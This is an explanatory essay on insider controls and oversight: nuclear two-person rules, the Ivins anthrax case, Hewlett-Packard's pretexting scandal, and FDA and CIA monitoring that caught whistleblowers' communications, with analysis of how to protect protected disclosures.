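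Launching a land-based Minuteman missile involves several of these checks.

1. The launch order arrives as a coded message, and two officers in an underground capsule each decode it.
2. They open a safe with two locks. Each officer knows the combination to only one of them. Inside are sealed codes, which they compare with the message to confirm that it is genuine.
3. They enter an unlock code that came with the order. The crew does not have this code beforehand.
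4. Both officers turn their launch switches at the same time. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.
5. Two officers in a second capsule do the same. Any other capsule in the squadron can send a command to block the launch.

Many bombs and warheads also contain a coded lock called a permissive action link, which prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. On newer versions, entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon. Soldiers who seized such a bomb, or a general who wanted to start a war, could not set it off without the code.

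The distance between the switches and the code for the lock are the same for every officer, so nobody has to decide who is loyal. These controls also produce no false positives in the usual sense, because an honest officer who cannot act alone has to wait for a colleague but does not become a suspect.

The arithmetic is also very favourable. Suppose that one officer in 1,000 would misuse a weapon, and that commanders pair officers at random.

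chance that both would misuse it = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

This assumes the two officers' intentions are unrelated, which is often untrue. Friends can plot together, and a lieutenant may turn a switch because a captain says so. Dumas (2001) argues that giving a responsibility to a group does not by itself protect against error, illness or malevolence. When Abrams wrote, American submarines had no coded locks on their missiles, so a captain and several officers could physically have launched them without permission. The Navy relied on enough of them refusing to join in. A Pentagon review in 1994 called for coded controls on submarines by 1997.

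A lock's security also depends on the people who manage its code. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that for years the unlock code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, because the Air Force worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one. The Air Force has denied this.

### Missed warning signs

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Scott Sagan of Stanford drew ten lessons from organisations' failures to stop insiders. Several are warnings against assuming, for instance, that the problem exists only in other organisations, that background checks will solve it, that insiders will not conspire or that staff follow the security rules. Their examples include the 1984 murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her bodyguards.

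They also caution against assuming that someone will notice a warning sign and act on it. A colleague who reports a friend may end the friend's career, and will look foolish or disloyal if nothing is wrong. Managers do not want to lose skilled staff or admit that they hired badly. Often several people each know one worrying fact, and nobody puts the facts together.

Two men certified as reliable at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State showed warning signs that nobody reported to their superiors. In January 1989 Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine guarding nuclear weapons there, shot himself in a watchtower. For weeks he had talked about suicide and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. A year later Shyam Drizpaul, who helped to operate a submarine's missiles, killed two crewmates and a shop assistant before killing himself. A lawyer for his family disputed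 this account. Others knew that Drizpaul drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and said he was a trained assassin.

The vetting failed badly in these cases, and several people died. Still, neither man misused a nuclear weapon, and either would have needed other people's help to do so.

More inspections do not necessarily improve vetting. GAO reports that official reviews in 2014 found the reliability programmes too complex, and that frequent, intrusive inspections had left units more focused on passing the next inspection than on whether their people were reliable.

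### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Five people died and another 17 fell ill. The FBI first focused on Steven Hatfill, a former army researcher, who later received a settlement worth $5.8 million from the government. It then turned to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case and said he had acted alone.

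Bunn and Sagan use Ivins as an example of ignored warnings. In 2000 he emailed a colleague about his "paranoid, delusional thoughts", yet he kept working with anthrax, often alone at night. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts read his medical records with a judge's permission and reported in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from a clearance. The Army could have seen the relevant records if it had looked.

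However, the panel was examining a man whom the FBI had already identified as a murderer, which makes old warning signs look clearer than they were. The evidence was never tested in court. The FBI had genetically linked the spores to a flask in Ivins's care, but a National Research Council committee concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where they came from. Congress's auditors criticised the genetic testing in 2014. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the powder in his laboratory without anyone noticing. The FBI also relied on the late nights Ivins spent in the laboratory shortly before the mailings, for which he had no convincing explanation.

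Whether or not Ivins mailed the anthrax letters, the Army should have acted on what he told people about his mental state, for his own sake as well as everyone else's. A two-person rule in the laboratory would have been even more useful. It would have made the crime much harder to commit if he was guilty, and given him a witness to what he was doing on those nights if he was innocent.

### Major Hering's question

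The controls apply even to very senior officers. In 2013 the military removed Vice Admiral Tim Giardina, the second-in-command of America's nuclear forces, during an investigation into counterfeit casino chips. It also removed Major General Michael Carey, who commanded the land-based missiles, over his drunken behaviour on a trip to Moscow. But both men had superiors who could remove them, and the reliability programme does not require the superior who approves a removal to be certified unless that person has other nuclear duties.

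The president is outside this system and undergoes no background investigation, psychological interview or drug test. To order a launch, the president uses a code from a card to prove his identity to officers at the Pentagon, who check that the order is authentic and send it to the crews. No procedure requires anyone to check that the order is lawful or sane. Advisers can object, but the president does not need their consent. For the president, the locks and the two-person rule partly serve to ensure that nobody else can use the weapons.

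In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a decorated rescue pilot from the Vietnam War, was training to become a missile launch officer. He asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off missile duty. When he could not get a satisfactory answer, he asked for a different job, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". He contested the discharge before an Air Force board of inquiry, lost, and later worked as a truck driver.

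The Air Force told the board that a launch officer had no need to know whether an order was lawful. This position is more defensible than it sounds, because enemy missiles could reach the United States within half an hour, and a threat to retaliate is only credible if crews obey quickly. Two officers in a bunker also cannot see the intelligence the president is acting on. If they could each decide whether he was sane, control of the weapons would pass from an elected civilian to the officers on duty.

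Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". He argued that an officer's commission obliged him to do what was right for the nation, whatever his orders, and that nobody turning a launch key could tell whether he was meeting that obligation. He wanted to know whether somebody higher up made the check that he could not make himself, but he did not demand a veto for every crew. The Air Force could not point to a procedure that required anyone to make that check.

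It was reasonable to bar an officer from missile duty if he might hesitate to launch. Ending his career is much harder to justify, since he had asked for other work and a rescue pilot does not launch nuclear weapons. His discharge also gave other officers a reason not to ask questions.

Less than a year after Hering asked his question, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger worried about the state of President Nixon, who was about to resign over Watergate. Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. He had no clear legal authority to do this, and it is uncertain whether the commanders would have complied.

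The argument for speed is convincing only when the United States is already under attack. A president who wants to use nuclear weapons first usually has time to consult someone. In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman therefore proposed requiring the defence secretary to certify that an order for first use is valid, and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. This would extend something like the two-person rule to the president, but the president could dismiss either official for refusing.

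## Hewlett-Packard's hunt for a leaker on its own board, 2005 to 2006

In 2005 and 2006 the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP) spied on its own directors and on journalists to find out who was leaking the board's discussions. The American Constitution restrains the government, not private employers, so HP's targets could not have used the constitutional arguments that Dorothy Bailey and William Greene made in court. But HP's investigators could not subpoena telephone records as the FBI can, so they got them by lying. They correctly identified the leaker, but the board's chair, the company's top lawyer and its ethics lawyer lost their jobs over the investigators' methods.

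### Why Patricia Dunn wanted an inquiry

The leaks began before Patricia Dunn became chair. In January 2005 the chief executive, Carly Fiorina, had an outside lawyer, Larry Sonsini, ask each director whether they were talking to the press. All of them denied it, including George Keyworth, a physicist who had advised President Reagan. The board dismissed Fiorina the next month and made Dunn its non-executive chair, so she led the board but had no staff and did not manage the company.

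Dunn testified under oath at a congressional hearing on 28 September 2006, which the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006) reproduces in full. She said that seven of nine directors had told her individually that finding the leaker should be her top priority after hiring a new chief executive. The board never voted on it. Directors cannot speak frankly if they expect to read their words in a newspaper, and leaks give some investors an unfair advantage. According to Dunn, leaks in January 2006 concerned another listed company, CSC, and may have moved its share price by as much as 8%.

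The first inquiry ran from April to August 2005 and did not identify the leaker. After the leaks of January 2006, Dunn asked for another. She suggested hiring an outside firm such as Kroll, but HP's general counsel, Ann Baskins, wanted her own department to do it. Baskins gave the job to Kevin Hunsaker, the lawyer responsible for business ethics.

### How the investigators got the records

HP's security managers used Ron DeLia, a private investigator who had worked for the company for about eight years. DeLia sent names to a firm called Action Research Group, which passed them to smaller subcontractors. The subcontractors rang phone companies, pretended to be the customers and asked for lists of their recent calls, a practice called pretexting. The lists went back to HP, where investigators looked for calls between directors and reporters. Pretexting in this sense is different from the pretext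 an employer gives for dismissing someone.

Mark Hurd, who became chief executive in April 2005, told Congress that investigators had targeted nine journalists, seven current or former directors and two employees, and members of their families. The investigators also followed Keyworth and his wife, looked into searching people's rubbish, and studied whether they could place undercover clerical workers in the San Francisco offices of the *Wall Street Journal* and the news site CNET.

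In February 2006 the team posed as a disgruntled HP employee called Jacob and emailed false company news to Dawn Kawamoto, a CNET reporter. The email had an attachment containing a tracer that would report roughly where someone had opened it. The team hoped that Kawamoto would forward the email to Keyworth to confirm the news. Dunn later heard that it had not worked.

### Who knew, and what the lawyers advised

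| Person | Role at HP | Knowledge of the methods | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann Baskins | General counsel | Wrote "use pretext to extract info" in her notes of June 2005 | Asked Hunsaker to confirm that it was legal |
| Kevin Hunsaker | Ethics lawyer who ran the 2006 inquiry | A security manager told him in January 2006 that callers used "some ruse" on phone operators | Wrote back "I shouldn't have asked" and carried on |
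| Patricia Dunn | Chair | Knew about the phone records and the Jacob email, but denies knowing about the impersonation | Asked for assurances that everything was legal |
| Mark Hurd | Chief executive | Knew about the Jacob email, and did not read a March 2006 report describing the methods | Approved the email's wording |
| Vincent Nye and Fred Adler | In-house investigators | Learned in early February 2006 that the team had Keyworth's personal phone records | Objected |

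Nye wrote to his manager on 7 February that the method was "unethical at the least, and probably illegal", and asked him to stop it at once. Ten days earlier, Adler, a retired law enforcement officer, had told Hunsaker that HP could not legally get such records unless it paid the bill or had the customer's consent. Adler did not object to all intrusive methods, since the tracer was his idea and he defended it at the hearing. His manager took the two men's concerns to Hunsaker and was told that at least two lawyers had reviewed the method and found it lawful.

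One of those lawyers was Hunsaker himself and the other, John Kiernan, represented DeLia, so the people whose conduct was in doubt had supplied both opinions. The subcommittee's chairman, Ed Whitfield, said that a law clerk had written Kiernan's opinion. California law already made it a crime to obtain customer records from a public utility by impersonation, and Whitfield read the statute aloud at the hearing.

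Nye and Adler had no better place to take their concerns. An employee with an ethical concern would normally go to the ethics lawyer, but that was Hunsaker, who was running the operation. Adler testified that if they had gone over Hunsaker's head to Baskins, Dunn or Hurd, the complaint would have gone straight back, presumably to him.

The same thing happened in June 2006 to a much more powerful critic, Thomas Perkins, who had just left the board. He complained about the methods to Sonsini, who asked Baskins and Hunsaker what they had done and then told Perkins by email that the process appeared to have been "well done and within legal limits". Sonsini later insisted that he had only been passing on what HP's lawyers told him. In August the board asked his firm to investigate properly, and the firm concluded that the methods might well have broken the California statute.

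### The quarrel between Dunn and Perkins

Perkins was a wealthy venture capitalist and a friend and ally of Keyworth's. He chaired the board's committee on nominations and governance. He wanted the committee to discuss strategy, while Dunn wanted it to update HP's rules.

Dunn told the investigators which directors had wanted an inquiry and which had not. Keyworth was one of those who had not asked for it. This was useful information because a leaker would naturally oppose a hunt for leakers, but a director who thought the hunt unwise might oppose it too. The investigators were also interested in Perkins, and in January 2006 Hunsaker asked Adler whether there was any lawful way to read Perkins's text messages.

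The board heard the results on 18 May 2006. *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2007), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, describes the meeting. The head of the audit committee presented the findings, and Keyworth explained himself and left the room. Perkins considered the offence fairly minor and argued that somebody should have warned Keyworth privately. He believed Dunn had agreed to do this without naming the leaker to the board, which she denies. After about 90 minutes the directors voted by secret ballot to ask Keyworth to resign. He refused, and they could not force him out because only shareholders can remove a director. Perkins resigned immediately.

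Dunn probably did not set out to remove her opponents. Most directors had asked for the inquiry, the leaks were real, and the investigators treated her as a suspect and obtained her phone records too. In this respect HP was fairer than most organisations that have hunted for insiders. But she received progress reports and three briefings, while most directors heard only that an inquiry was under way. The search was honest, but it still became a weapon in a boardroom quarrel because the quarrel was partly about what to do with the leaker.

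### Perkins insists on an explanation

The SEC found that Perkins resigned over the decisions to take the findings to the full board and to ask Keyworth to leave, although popular accounts often say he resigned in protest against the spying. Dunn testified that nobody at the meeting questioned how the investigators had got their evidence. Perkins began asking about their methods only after he had left.

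Perkins had two advantages over Nye and Adler: his own lawyer, Viet Dinh, who thought the methods were illegal, and a disclosure rule. When a director of a listed company resigns because of a disagreement over its operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement in a public filing, show the director the text and publish any letter he writes in reply. On 22 May HP announced that Perkins had resigned but gave no reason, because its lawyers had decided that his disagreement was with Dunn and not with the company.

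That summer Perkins's phone company confirmed in writing that someone had impersonated him to get his records. He pressed HP to correct its filing, and the SEC's staff also began asking questions. HP disclosed the leak inquiry and its use of pretexting on 6 September, fifteen weeks after the first filing. The rule did not make HP honest in May, and its main value was giving Perkins a specific legal complaint that a regulator had to take seriously.

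### Dunn's defence

In her defence, Dunn testified that the inquiry had attributed seven of ten leaks to Keyworth and that he had later confessed to them. The hunt had therefore succeeded after polite questions had failed. Anna Eshoo, the congresswoman for HP's home district, was sympathetic and asked several times what a company could lawfully do about a director who kept leaking. Sonsini answered that it could sue him for breaching his duties or hope that shareholders would replace him.

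Dunn also said that she was neither a lawyer nor an investigator and had relied on people who were. She had repeatedly asked whether the work was legal, and they had always told her it was. Directors have to rely, within reason, on what managers tell them, because they cannot check everything themselves.

It is harder to believe that Dunn did not know about the impersonation. DeLia told Sonsini's firm he had no doubt that he had discussed it with her. According to the firm's notes of its interview with Dunn, she thought someone had probably told her about "false pretenses". But she disputed the notes, and DeLia had an obvious motive to share the blame. She said she had thought phone records were publicly available. A congressman found this unbelievable, though Sonsini, one of Silicon Valley's best-known lawyers, also said he had not known what pretexting was.

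Even by her own account, she knew about the fake employee. She replied to the proposal, "I think this is very clever", and referred the team to Hurd for approval. Hurd said he remembered approving the email's content but not the tracer. Each could point to someone else who was supposed to decide whether the methods were acceptable.

### Charges, settlements and a new law

Ten witnesses at the September hearing, including Baskins, Hunsaker and DeLia, refused to answer questions to avoid incriminating themselves. Baskins had just resigned with a package that one congressman put at more than $3.6 million. Dunn, two other directors and at least two more senior executives also left over the affair, according to the Honolulu Advertiser. Hurd kept his job and, as JURIST's *HP braces for ‘pretexting’ hearing after board chair resigns* (2006) reports, took Dunn's as well. This gave one man both of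 the company's top posts after a scandal about unchecked power at the top, although HP appointed a lead independent director to balance him.

On 4 October California's attorney general, Bill Lockyer, charged Dunn, Hunsaker, DeLia and two other contractors with four felonies each, including identity theft and conspiracy. In March 2007 a judge dismissed the case against Dunn, who was seriously ill with cancer. Hunsaker, DeLia and one of the contractors pleaded no contest to a lesser offence, and the judge agreed to drop their charges once they had done 96 hours of community service. The remaining contractor, Bryan Wagner, who was last in the chain of contractors, pleaded guilty in a federal court, which sentenced him to three months in prison in 2012.

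HP settled Lockyer's civil claims in December 2006 for $14.5 million. Of this, $13.5 million went into a fund for investigating privacy and piracy offences, $650,000 was a penalty and $350,000 covered the state's costs. HP's revenue that year was about $92 billion, so it took in the whole sum in less than an hour and a half. The SEC did not fine HP for failing to explain Perkins's resignation, and HP admitted no guilt, according to the Associated Press' *Hewlett-Packard settles SEC claim over director’s resignation tied to spying scandal* (2007). The publicity and the lost careers probably did much more than these penalties to deter other companies.

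Congress had been considering laws against pretexting before HP's inquiry became public. The House committee unanimously approved a bill in March 2006, but the full House never held the vote scheduled for 2 May. At the end of September Congress still had not agreed on a law, according to JURIST's *Wireless providers back pretexting ban at House hearing* (2006). The scandal helped pass a different bill, the Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2007. Under the act, anyone who obtains confidential phone records from a phone company by deception faces up to ten years in prison.

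### What a private or founder-controlled company would lack

Nye and Adler understood the problem three months before Perkins resigned, and they knew far more about it than he did. Their objections failed because everyone who could act on them relied on Hunsaker's opinion. Perkins succeeded partly because he was rich, he had his own lawyer, and the chair could not dismiss him. A founder who controls most of a company's votes can usually replace a troublesome director, so a director in Perkins's position at such a company might be removed before finding out anything. An investor with a contractual right to a board seat would be safer from removal.

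The disclosure rule applies only to companies whose securities are registered with the SEC. If a director leaves a privately held company after a dispute, the company can keep the dispute and the departure private, and the director may have signed a confidentiality agreement. A founder-controlled company with listed shares would still have to follow the rule.

A state attorney general can prosecute crimes at any company, whoever owns it, but Lockyer had a crime to prosecute at HP because its investigators wanted records that HP did not own. Adler explained that HP employees sign an agreement letting the company examine anything on its network, including their email and calls on company phones. If the leaker had used those, HP could have caught him without deceiving anyone, and no phone company would have held evidence of the search. A prosecutor would probably have nothing to investigate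 if an AI lab looked for leakers only in its own systems, which may be all that OpenAI did before its dismissals in 2026.

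## Employee monitoring turned on whistleblowers at the FDA and the CIA

In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitored its own computers to find a leaker, so it didn't need to deceive phone companies as Hewlett-Packard's investigators had. The FDA decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Several of its scientists had complained that managers were approving unsafe ones, and managers suspected them of giving companies' secrets to the press. The FDA's monitoring software recorded what the scientists wrote to Congress, to their lawyers and to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), an independent agency that protects federal whistleblowers. In 2014 the CIA read emails about whistleblowers' complaints while looking for spies.

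### Robert Smith's laptop

From 2007, scientists in the FDA's medical devices centre objected to the marketing of devices for detecting breast and colon cancer. They complained to Congress, the OSC and, in January 2009, President-elect Obama's transition team. Internal documents also reached newspapers. In March 2010 *The New York Times* reported that managers wanted to approve General Electric's CT scans for colon cancer screening despite scientists' objections. The article quoted Robert Smith, a medical officer at the centre. General Electric's lawyers complained that the FDA had breached the company's confidentiality and asked the agency to investigate.

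The FDA had good reason to do so. Companies give it confidential details of unreleased products, and its staff can commit a crime by disclosing trade secrets. Smith was also a reasonable suspect, because when the centre checked who had opened the files involved in an earlier leak, only Smith had done so without a valid reason. This comes from *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014), by the Office of Inspector General at Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department.

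The centre's director, Jeffrey Shuren, asked his executive officer, Ruth McKee, to find ways to identify the leaker. On 22 April 2010 contractors installed a program called Spector 360 on Smith's laptop without telling him. It took a screenshot every five seconds and recorded every keystroke, including passwords for private email and online banking. The contractors also used a program called EnCase to copy hard drives and any attached memory sticks, and to recover deleted files. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone looked at the keystrokes or logged in to the scientists' private accounts, though the screenshots already showed any private email that a scientist opened at work.

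The managers who ran the search belonged to the organisation that the scientists had accused, and nobody monitored those managers. Normally the FDA's internal affairs office would have handled a leak. But Shuren testified that the commissioner had told that office not to investigate employees who had made allegations against the agency, after Senator Chuck Grassley objected to such inquiries. The commissioner presumably wanted to protect whistleblowers. In place of internal affairs, managers with no training in investigations did the job with computer contractors, and no lawyer advised them beforehand.

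### From trade secrets to Congress

McKee gave the contractors a short list of search terms, including "colonography", the letter K followed by numbers, which identifies an application to sell a device, and the names of colleagues whose reports Smith had allegedly written for them. These terms suited a leak inquiry, but they would also appear in a complaint to Congress about the same scanner. Spector 360 could not be limited to relevant material, so the contractors went through tens of thousands of screenshots by hand. Nobody told them to leave out messages to Congress or lawyers.

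In early June the contractors sent the FDA's chief information officer an interim report that sorted the people Smith dealt with into groups. The "ancillary" group included a member of Congress and congressional staff. The contractors also wrote that members of Congress might be acting as "conduits to the press". The inquiry had started with one newspaper article, but by the end of June it covered a network of critics. The FDA had begun monitoring a second scientist, Paul Hardy, in May, and on 30 June it added three more, partly because of their emails with Smith.

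The FDA collected drafts of the scientists' complaints to the OSC, including notes in the margins. McKee later told congressional investigators that she had thought monitoring was "fair game". When they asked Shuren why he had not narrowed the search after learning that it included messages to Congress, he said it "just didn't dawn on me". Both answers are believable, and the inspector general found no evidence that anyone had set out to capture messages to Congress.

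The FDA put Smith on leave in July 2010 and let his contract expire at the end of the month. By October 2011 it had also let another scientist's appointment lapse, given notice of dismissal to a third and removed Hardy. The fifth kept their job. Smith's managers had tried to end his contract two years earlier, but the commissioner's office had stopped them. Shuren said that Smith had made the workplace "toxic" and that colleagues were afraid to speak up. If he was right, the managers could have dealt with Smith's behaviour openly, without recording his screen. Their history with him gave them a motive to keep looking until they found something, though it does not show that the leak inquiry was a pretext.

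### What two reviews found

Smith and several colleagues sued the FDA in January 2012. That May, a contractor hired to print the surveillance records put about 80,000 pages of them on a public website, where they stayed for six days. The National Whistleblowers Center, an advocacy group, found the pages through Google. The search for a leaker had therefore exposed confidential FDA documents as well as the scientists' confidential messages.

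Two official reviews came out in February 2014. One was the House Oversight Committee's *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), which the committee's Republican staff wrote with Grassley's office. The report took no position on whether the devices were dangerous. It concluded that the surveillance was unlawful to the extent that it covered messages to Congress and the OSC, and that the surveillance had never identified the newspapers' source.

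The inspector general's review was more favourable to the FDA. The inspector general found the worry about leaks reasonable and noted that staff saw a notice at every log-in saying they had no right of privacy. But the inspector general also said the FDA should have taken legal advice before it started monitoring, and left the question of legality to the courts. House Democrats cited the review to defend the surveillance, according to the Associated Press' *Republicans blast FDA monitoring of whistleblowers* (2014).

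The reviews disagree less than their tone suggests. The monitoring did turn up disclosures, but they did not show who had talked to the newspapers. In spring 2011 the FDA apologised to several companies because an employee had emailed their confidential information outside the agency. Shuren wrote that Smith had sent such information to a former FDA scientist.

The congressional staff also asked why the FDA had recorded Smith's new activity to investigate a past leak, when a contractor admitted he could have searched old emails on the FDA's servers. Part of the answer, according to the inspector general's review, is that leakers usually use private webmail, which leaves few traces. That may justify watching someone for a few weeks, but not watching five people, at least one of them for more than a year, without excluding anything.

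Outside officials did little to stop the monitoring. In 2010 the inspector general's office and the Justice Department both declined to pursue the scientists, but the FDA kept watching some of them. The inspector general's office received excerpts from the surveillance that June, but did not review the FDA's conduct of it until the health secretary asked it to in July 2012, following a newspaper report.

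### The CIA reads a whistleblower official's email

After the Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen spy cases, the CIA had strong reasons to monitor its computers. But counterintelligence monitoring also picked up the correspondence of Daniel Meyer, whose job was to help whistleblowers across the US intelligence agencies and protect them from retaliation.

Meyer worked for Charles McCullough, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies as a whole. On 19 March 2014 the CIA's security staff told McCullough that "routine counterintelligence (CI) monitoring" had led them to emails between Meyer and congressional staff. Most of the emails were about whistleblowers' complaints. The security staff put excerpts in a report, and CIA leaders were briefed on it, according to a column in The Hill.

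McCullough notified Congress on 28 March and sent a clarification three days later. He called the collection "lawful and justified", according to The Washington Times (2018). But the Daily Caller News Foundation reports that he also feared it would compromise whistleblowers' confidentiality and have a "chilling effect". Even lawful monitoring can deter a CIA officer from writing to Meyer if the agency might read the message.

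One of the emails may have reached the person it criticised. The National Memo's *After CIA Gets Secret Whistleblower Email, Congress Worries About More Spying* cites unnamed people who said Meyer had written to Grassley's office about the CIA's inspector general, David Buckley. The allegation was that Buckley had failed to properly investigate the CIA's retaliation against an official who had helped Senate investigators. Buckley somehow obtained the email and raised it with McCullough. Nobody has confirmed this publicly.

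The public learned little about the emails for four years. McCullough's notices went only to the senior members of the intelligence committees, Eddington writes in Just Security. In April 2014, Grassley asked for the classified notices to be released. He obtained their release in November 2018 from a new inspector general, Michael Atkinson, who took about two weeks to grant it, according to *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community Delivers Declassified Congressional Notifications* (2018). Because Atkinson needed so little time, protecting secrets probably does not explain the earlier delay.

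### The search of the Senate's computers

In the same period, the CIA searched computers used by people investigating it. Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee were examining the agency's treatment of prisoners after the attacks of September 2001. They worked in a CIA building, on a network the agency had set up for them. The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, said former CIA director Leon Panetta had agreed not to monitor the staff's work, according to VICE News' *The Google Search That Made the CIA Spy on the US Senate*.

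The CIA suspected that the staff had obtained the Panetta Review, an internal CIA study that the agency regarded as privileged. It had a legitimate interest in finding out how they had got it, and could have asked the committee. Instead, CIA employees searched the staff's part of the network. A CIA lawyer also asked the Justice Department to consider whether the Senate staff had committed a crime. Feinstein described the search in a Senate speech on 11 March 2014, eight days before McCullough heard about Meyer's emails.

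That July, Buckley reported that five CIA employees (two lawyers and three technicians) had improperly accessed the committee's files or caused others to do so. Security staff had searched the Senate investigators' emails by keyword and read some of them. The accusation against the Senate staff rested on inaccurate information, and the three technicians had not been candid with him. The CIA's director, John Brennan, apologised to the committee. The Justice Department charged neither the CIA employees nor the Senate staff.

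Brennan could not have dismissed Buckley, because only the president can remove the CIA's inspector general. Brennan then appointed a board to consider discipline, and in January 2015 it recommended no punishment, partly because the rules for the shared network had been unclear. Feinstein was also in a far stronger position than an FDA scientist or a CIA officer, because she could make her accusation in the Senate without risking her job or prosecution.

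### A new accusation in 2026

James Erdman, a senior CIA officer, told a Senate committee under oath in May 2026 that the agency had illegally monitored a task force he served on. In written testimony attached to a letter from Senators Paul and Johnson (2026), he alleged that the monitoring covered computers, phones and contact with whistleblowers. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, created the task force in 2025 to declassify documents and examine subjects such as the origins of COVID-19. Grassley (2026) asked the intelligence inspector general to review the allegation.

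Former officials have since said the CIA tapped a secure line during a call with a whistleblower, according to a *Daily Mail* investigation summarised in Raw Story's *'The system won'* (2026). They also said the CIA's director had threatened to report task force members to prosecutors for improperly using classified systems. The CIA calls the allegations "demonstrably false conspiracies".

If members of the task force did misuse classified systems, the CIA had a reason to monitor them. The public evidence so far comes from one sworn witness and several unnamed officials, apparently all on one side of a bureaucratic fight. That evidence is enough to justify an inquiry but much too little to establish what happened.

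### Executive Order 13587

Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 700,000 documents from classified networks in 2010 and gave them to the website WikiLeaks. Some were clearly of public interest, such as a video of an American helicopter crew killing two Reuters employees. Many others were diplomatic cables, some of which named people who had spoken to American officials in confidence. Manning was caught because a hacker she had confided in reported her, not through the army's monitoring.

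President Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587, which required every agency that used classified computer networks to set up an insider threat programme. A task force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote common standards, which from November 2012 required agencies to monitor what people did on classified networks. The FDA's surveillance began before the order and did not depend on it, but the order made the kind of monitoring that caught Meyer's emails standard practice.

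Under the order, insider threat programmes "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The word "seek" weakens this protection. By the CIA's account, its security staff came across Meyer's emails during routine monitoring, so they could say that they had not been seeking whistleblowers. The OSC's guidance of June 2012, issued after the FDA affair, had the same weakness, because in it the OSC criticised monitoring "specifically designed to target" protected disclosures. The guidance also covered only messages to the OSC and inspectors general, not those to Congress. Like most executive orders, Obama's gives employees no right to sue if an agency ignores it.

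### What Edward Snowden's case shows

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), copied a huge number of secret files in Hawaii and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. The order had been in force for more than a year and a half, but the NSA had not yet installed its newest monitoring software at his site. As a system administrator, he also had innocent reasons to move large numbers of files. His case is therefore stronger evidence against patchy monitoring than against monitoring itself. The NSA later announced a two-person rule for system administrators.

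People still dispute whether Snowden could have used lawful channels. American officials say he could have gone to an inspector general or Congress. The NSA said it had found only one relevant email from him, which it published. In it, he asked the agency's lawyers a question about legal authorities but did not allege wrongdoing. Snowden says he raised his concerns with colleagues and supervisors.

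Snowden's defenders also point to Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had complained to the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional investigators before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged Drake under the Espionage Act in 2010, then dropped the serious charges shortly before trial. As a contractor, Snowden had even weaker protection against retaliation than Drake.

The strongest argument for Snowden is that the overseers already knew about the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. A secret court had approved it and the intelligence committees had been briefed. In 2015, after his disclosures, a federal appeals court ruled that the collection went beyond what Congress had authorised, and Congress ended it. A private complaint very probably would not have achieved this. But the House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that most of the files he took had nothing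 to do with Americans' privacy, and the failure of lawful channels on phone records does not justify taking those files.

### Attempts to filter out protected messages

Monitoring at the FDA, and in the case of Meyer's emails, began for a legitimate reason but picked up protected speech because the software recorded nearly everything and nobody was assigned to remove protected messages. Agencies have tried or promised several remedies.

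| Safeguard | Where | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search terms | FDA, 2010 | Whistleblowers' complaints contained the same words as leaks |
| A ban on seeking out whistleblowers | Executive Order 13587 | It does not clearly cover messages found by accident |
| An agreement not to monitor | CIA and Senate | CIA employees searched the files anyway |
| Registration of whistleblowers | FBI, according to Grassley | It would reveal who they are |
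| An assurance that leaders won't see the messages | Intelligence agencies, 2014 | CIA security had already briefed leaders about Meyer's emails |
| Approval by senior officials and lawyers | FDA, 2013 | Approved monitoring can still capture protected messages |

In an April 2014 Senate speech, excerpted on the blog emptywheel, Grassley said the FBI had told his staff that whistleblowers could register and its insider threat programme would then avoid them. Registering would identify whistleblowers who needed to stay anonymous, and a spy could also register to avoid scrutiny.

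That June, Grassley and Senator Ron Wyden asked how whistleblowers' messages would be handled under planned continuous monitoring of people with security clearances (Wilmoth, 2014, *Senators Demand Answers on Surveillance of Whistleblower Communications with Congress*). James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, answered that if monitoring staff came across a protected message, they had no intention of reporting it to agency leaders, but he did not promise that they would avoid reading it.

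The FDA's September 2013 policy was an improvement. A top official must approve monitoring in writing after legal review, and must limit its length and scope. This satisfied the health department's inspector general, but the congressional staff objected that FDA officials could still read protected messages and that nothing in the policy stopped them from using those messages to retaliate. The staff wanted the FDA to filter out such messages so that nobody kept or shared them.

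Filtering protected complaints out of monitoring is difficult. Trade secret law lets an FDA scientist send Congress a document that it would be a crime to send to a reporter, so a filter has to check a message's recipient as well as its contents. A screenshot of a half-written complaint may not show a recipient. If the filter ignored every message to a lawyer or a senator's office, a thief could send stolen documents that way undetected. Software that can read and sort text might now do much of this filtering before any person sees the messages, but whoever configures it could also make it search for complaints.

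Someone outside the investigation could review doubtful messages before investigators read them. American prosecutors already use separate "filter teams" to remove confidential legal correspondence from seized files. But in 2019 a federal appeals court stopped a filter team from reviewing a Baltimore law firm's emails, partly because the reviewers worked for the government that was investigating the firm. The same objection would apply to an agency that let its own security staff sort whistleblowers' messages.

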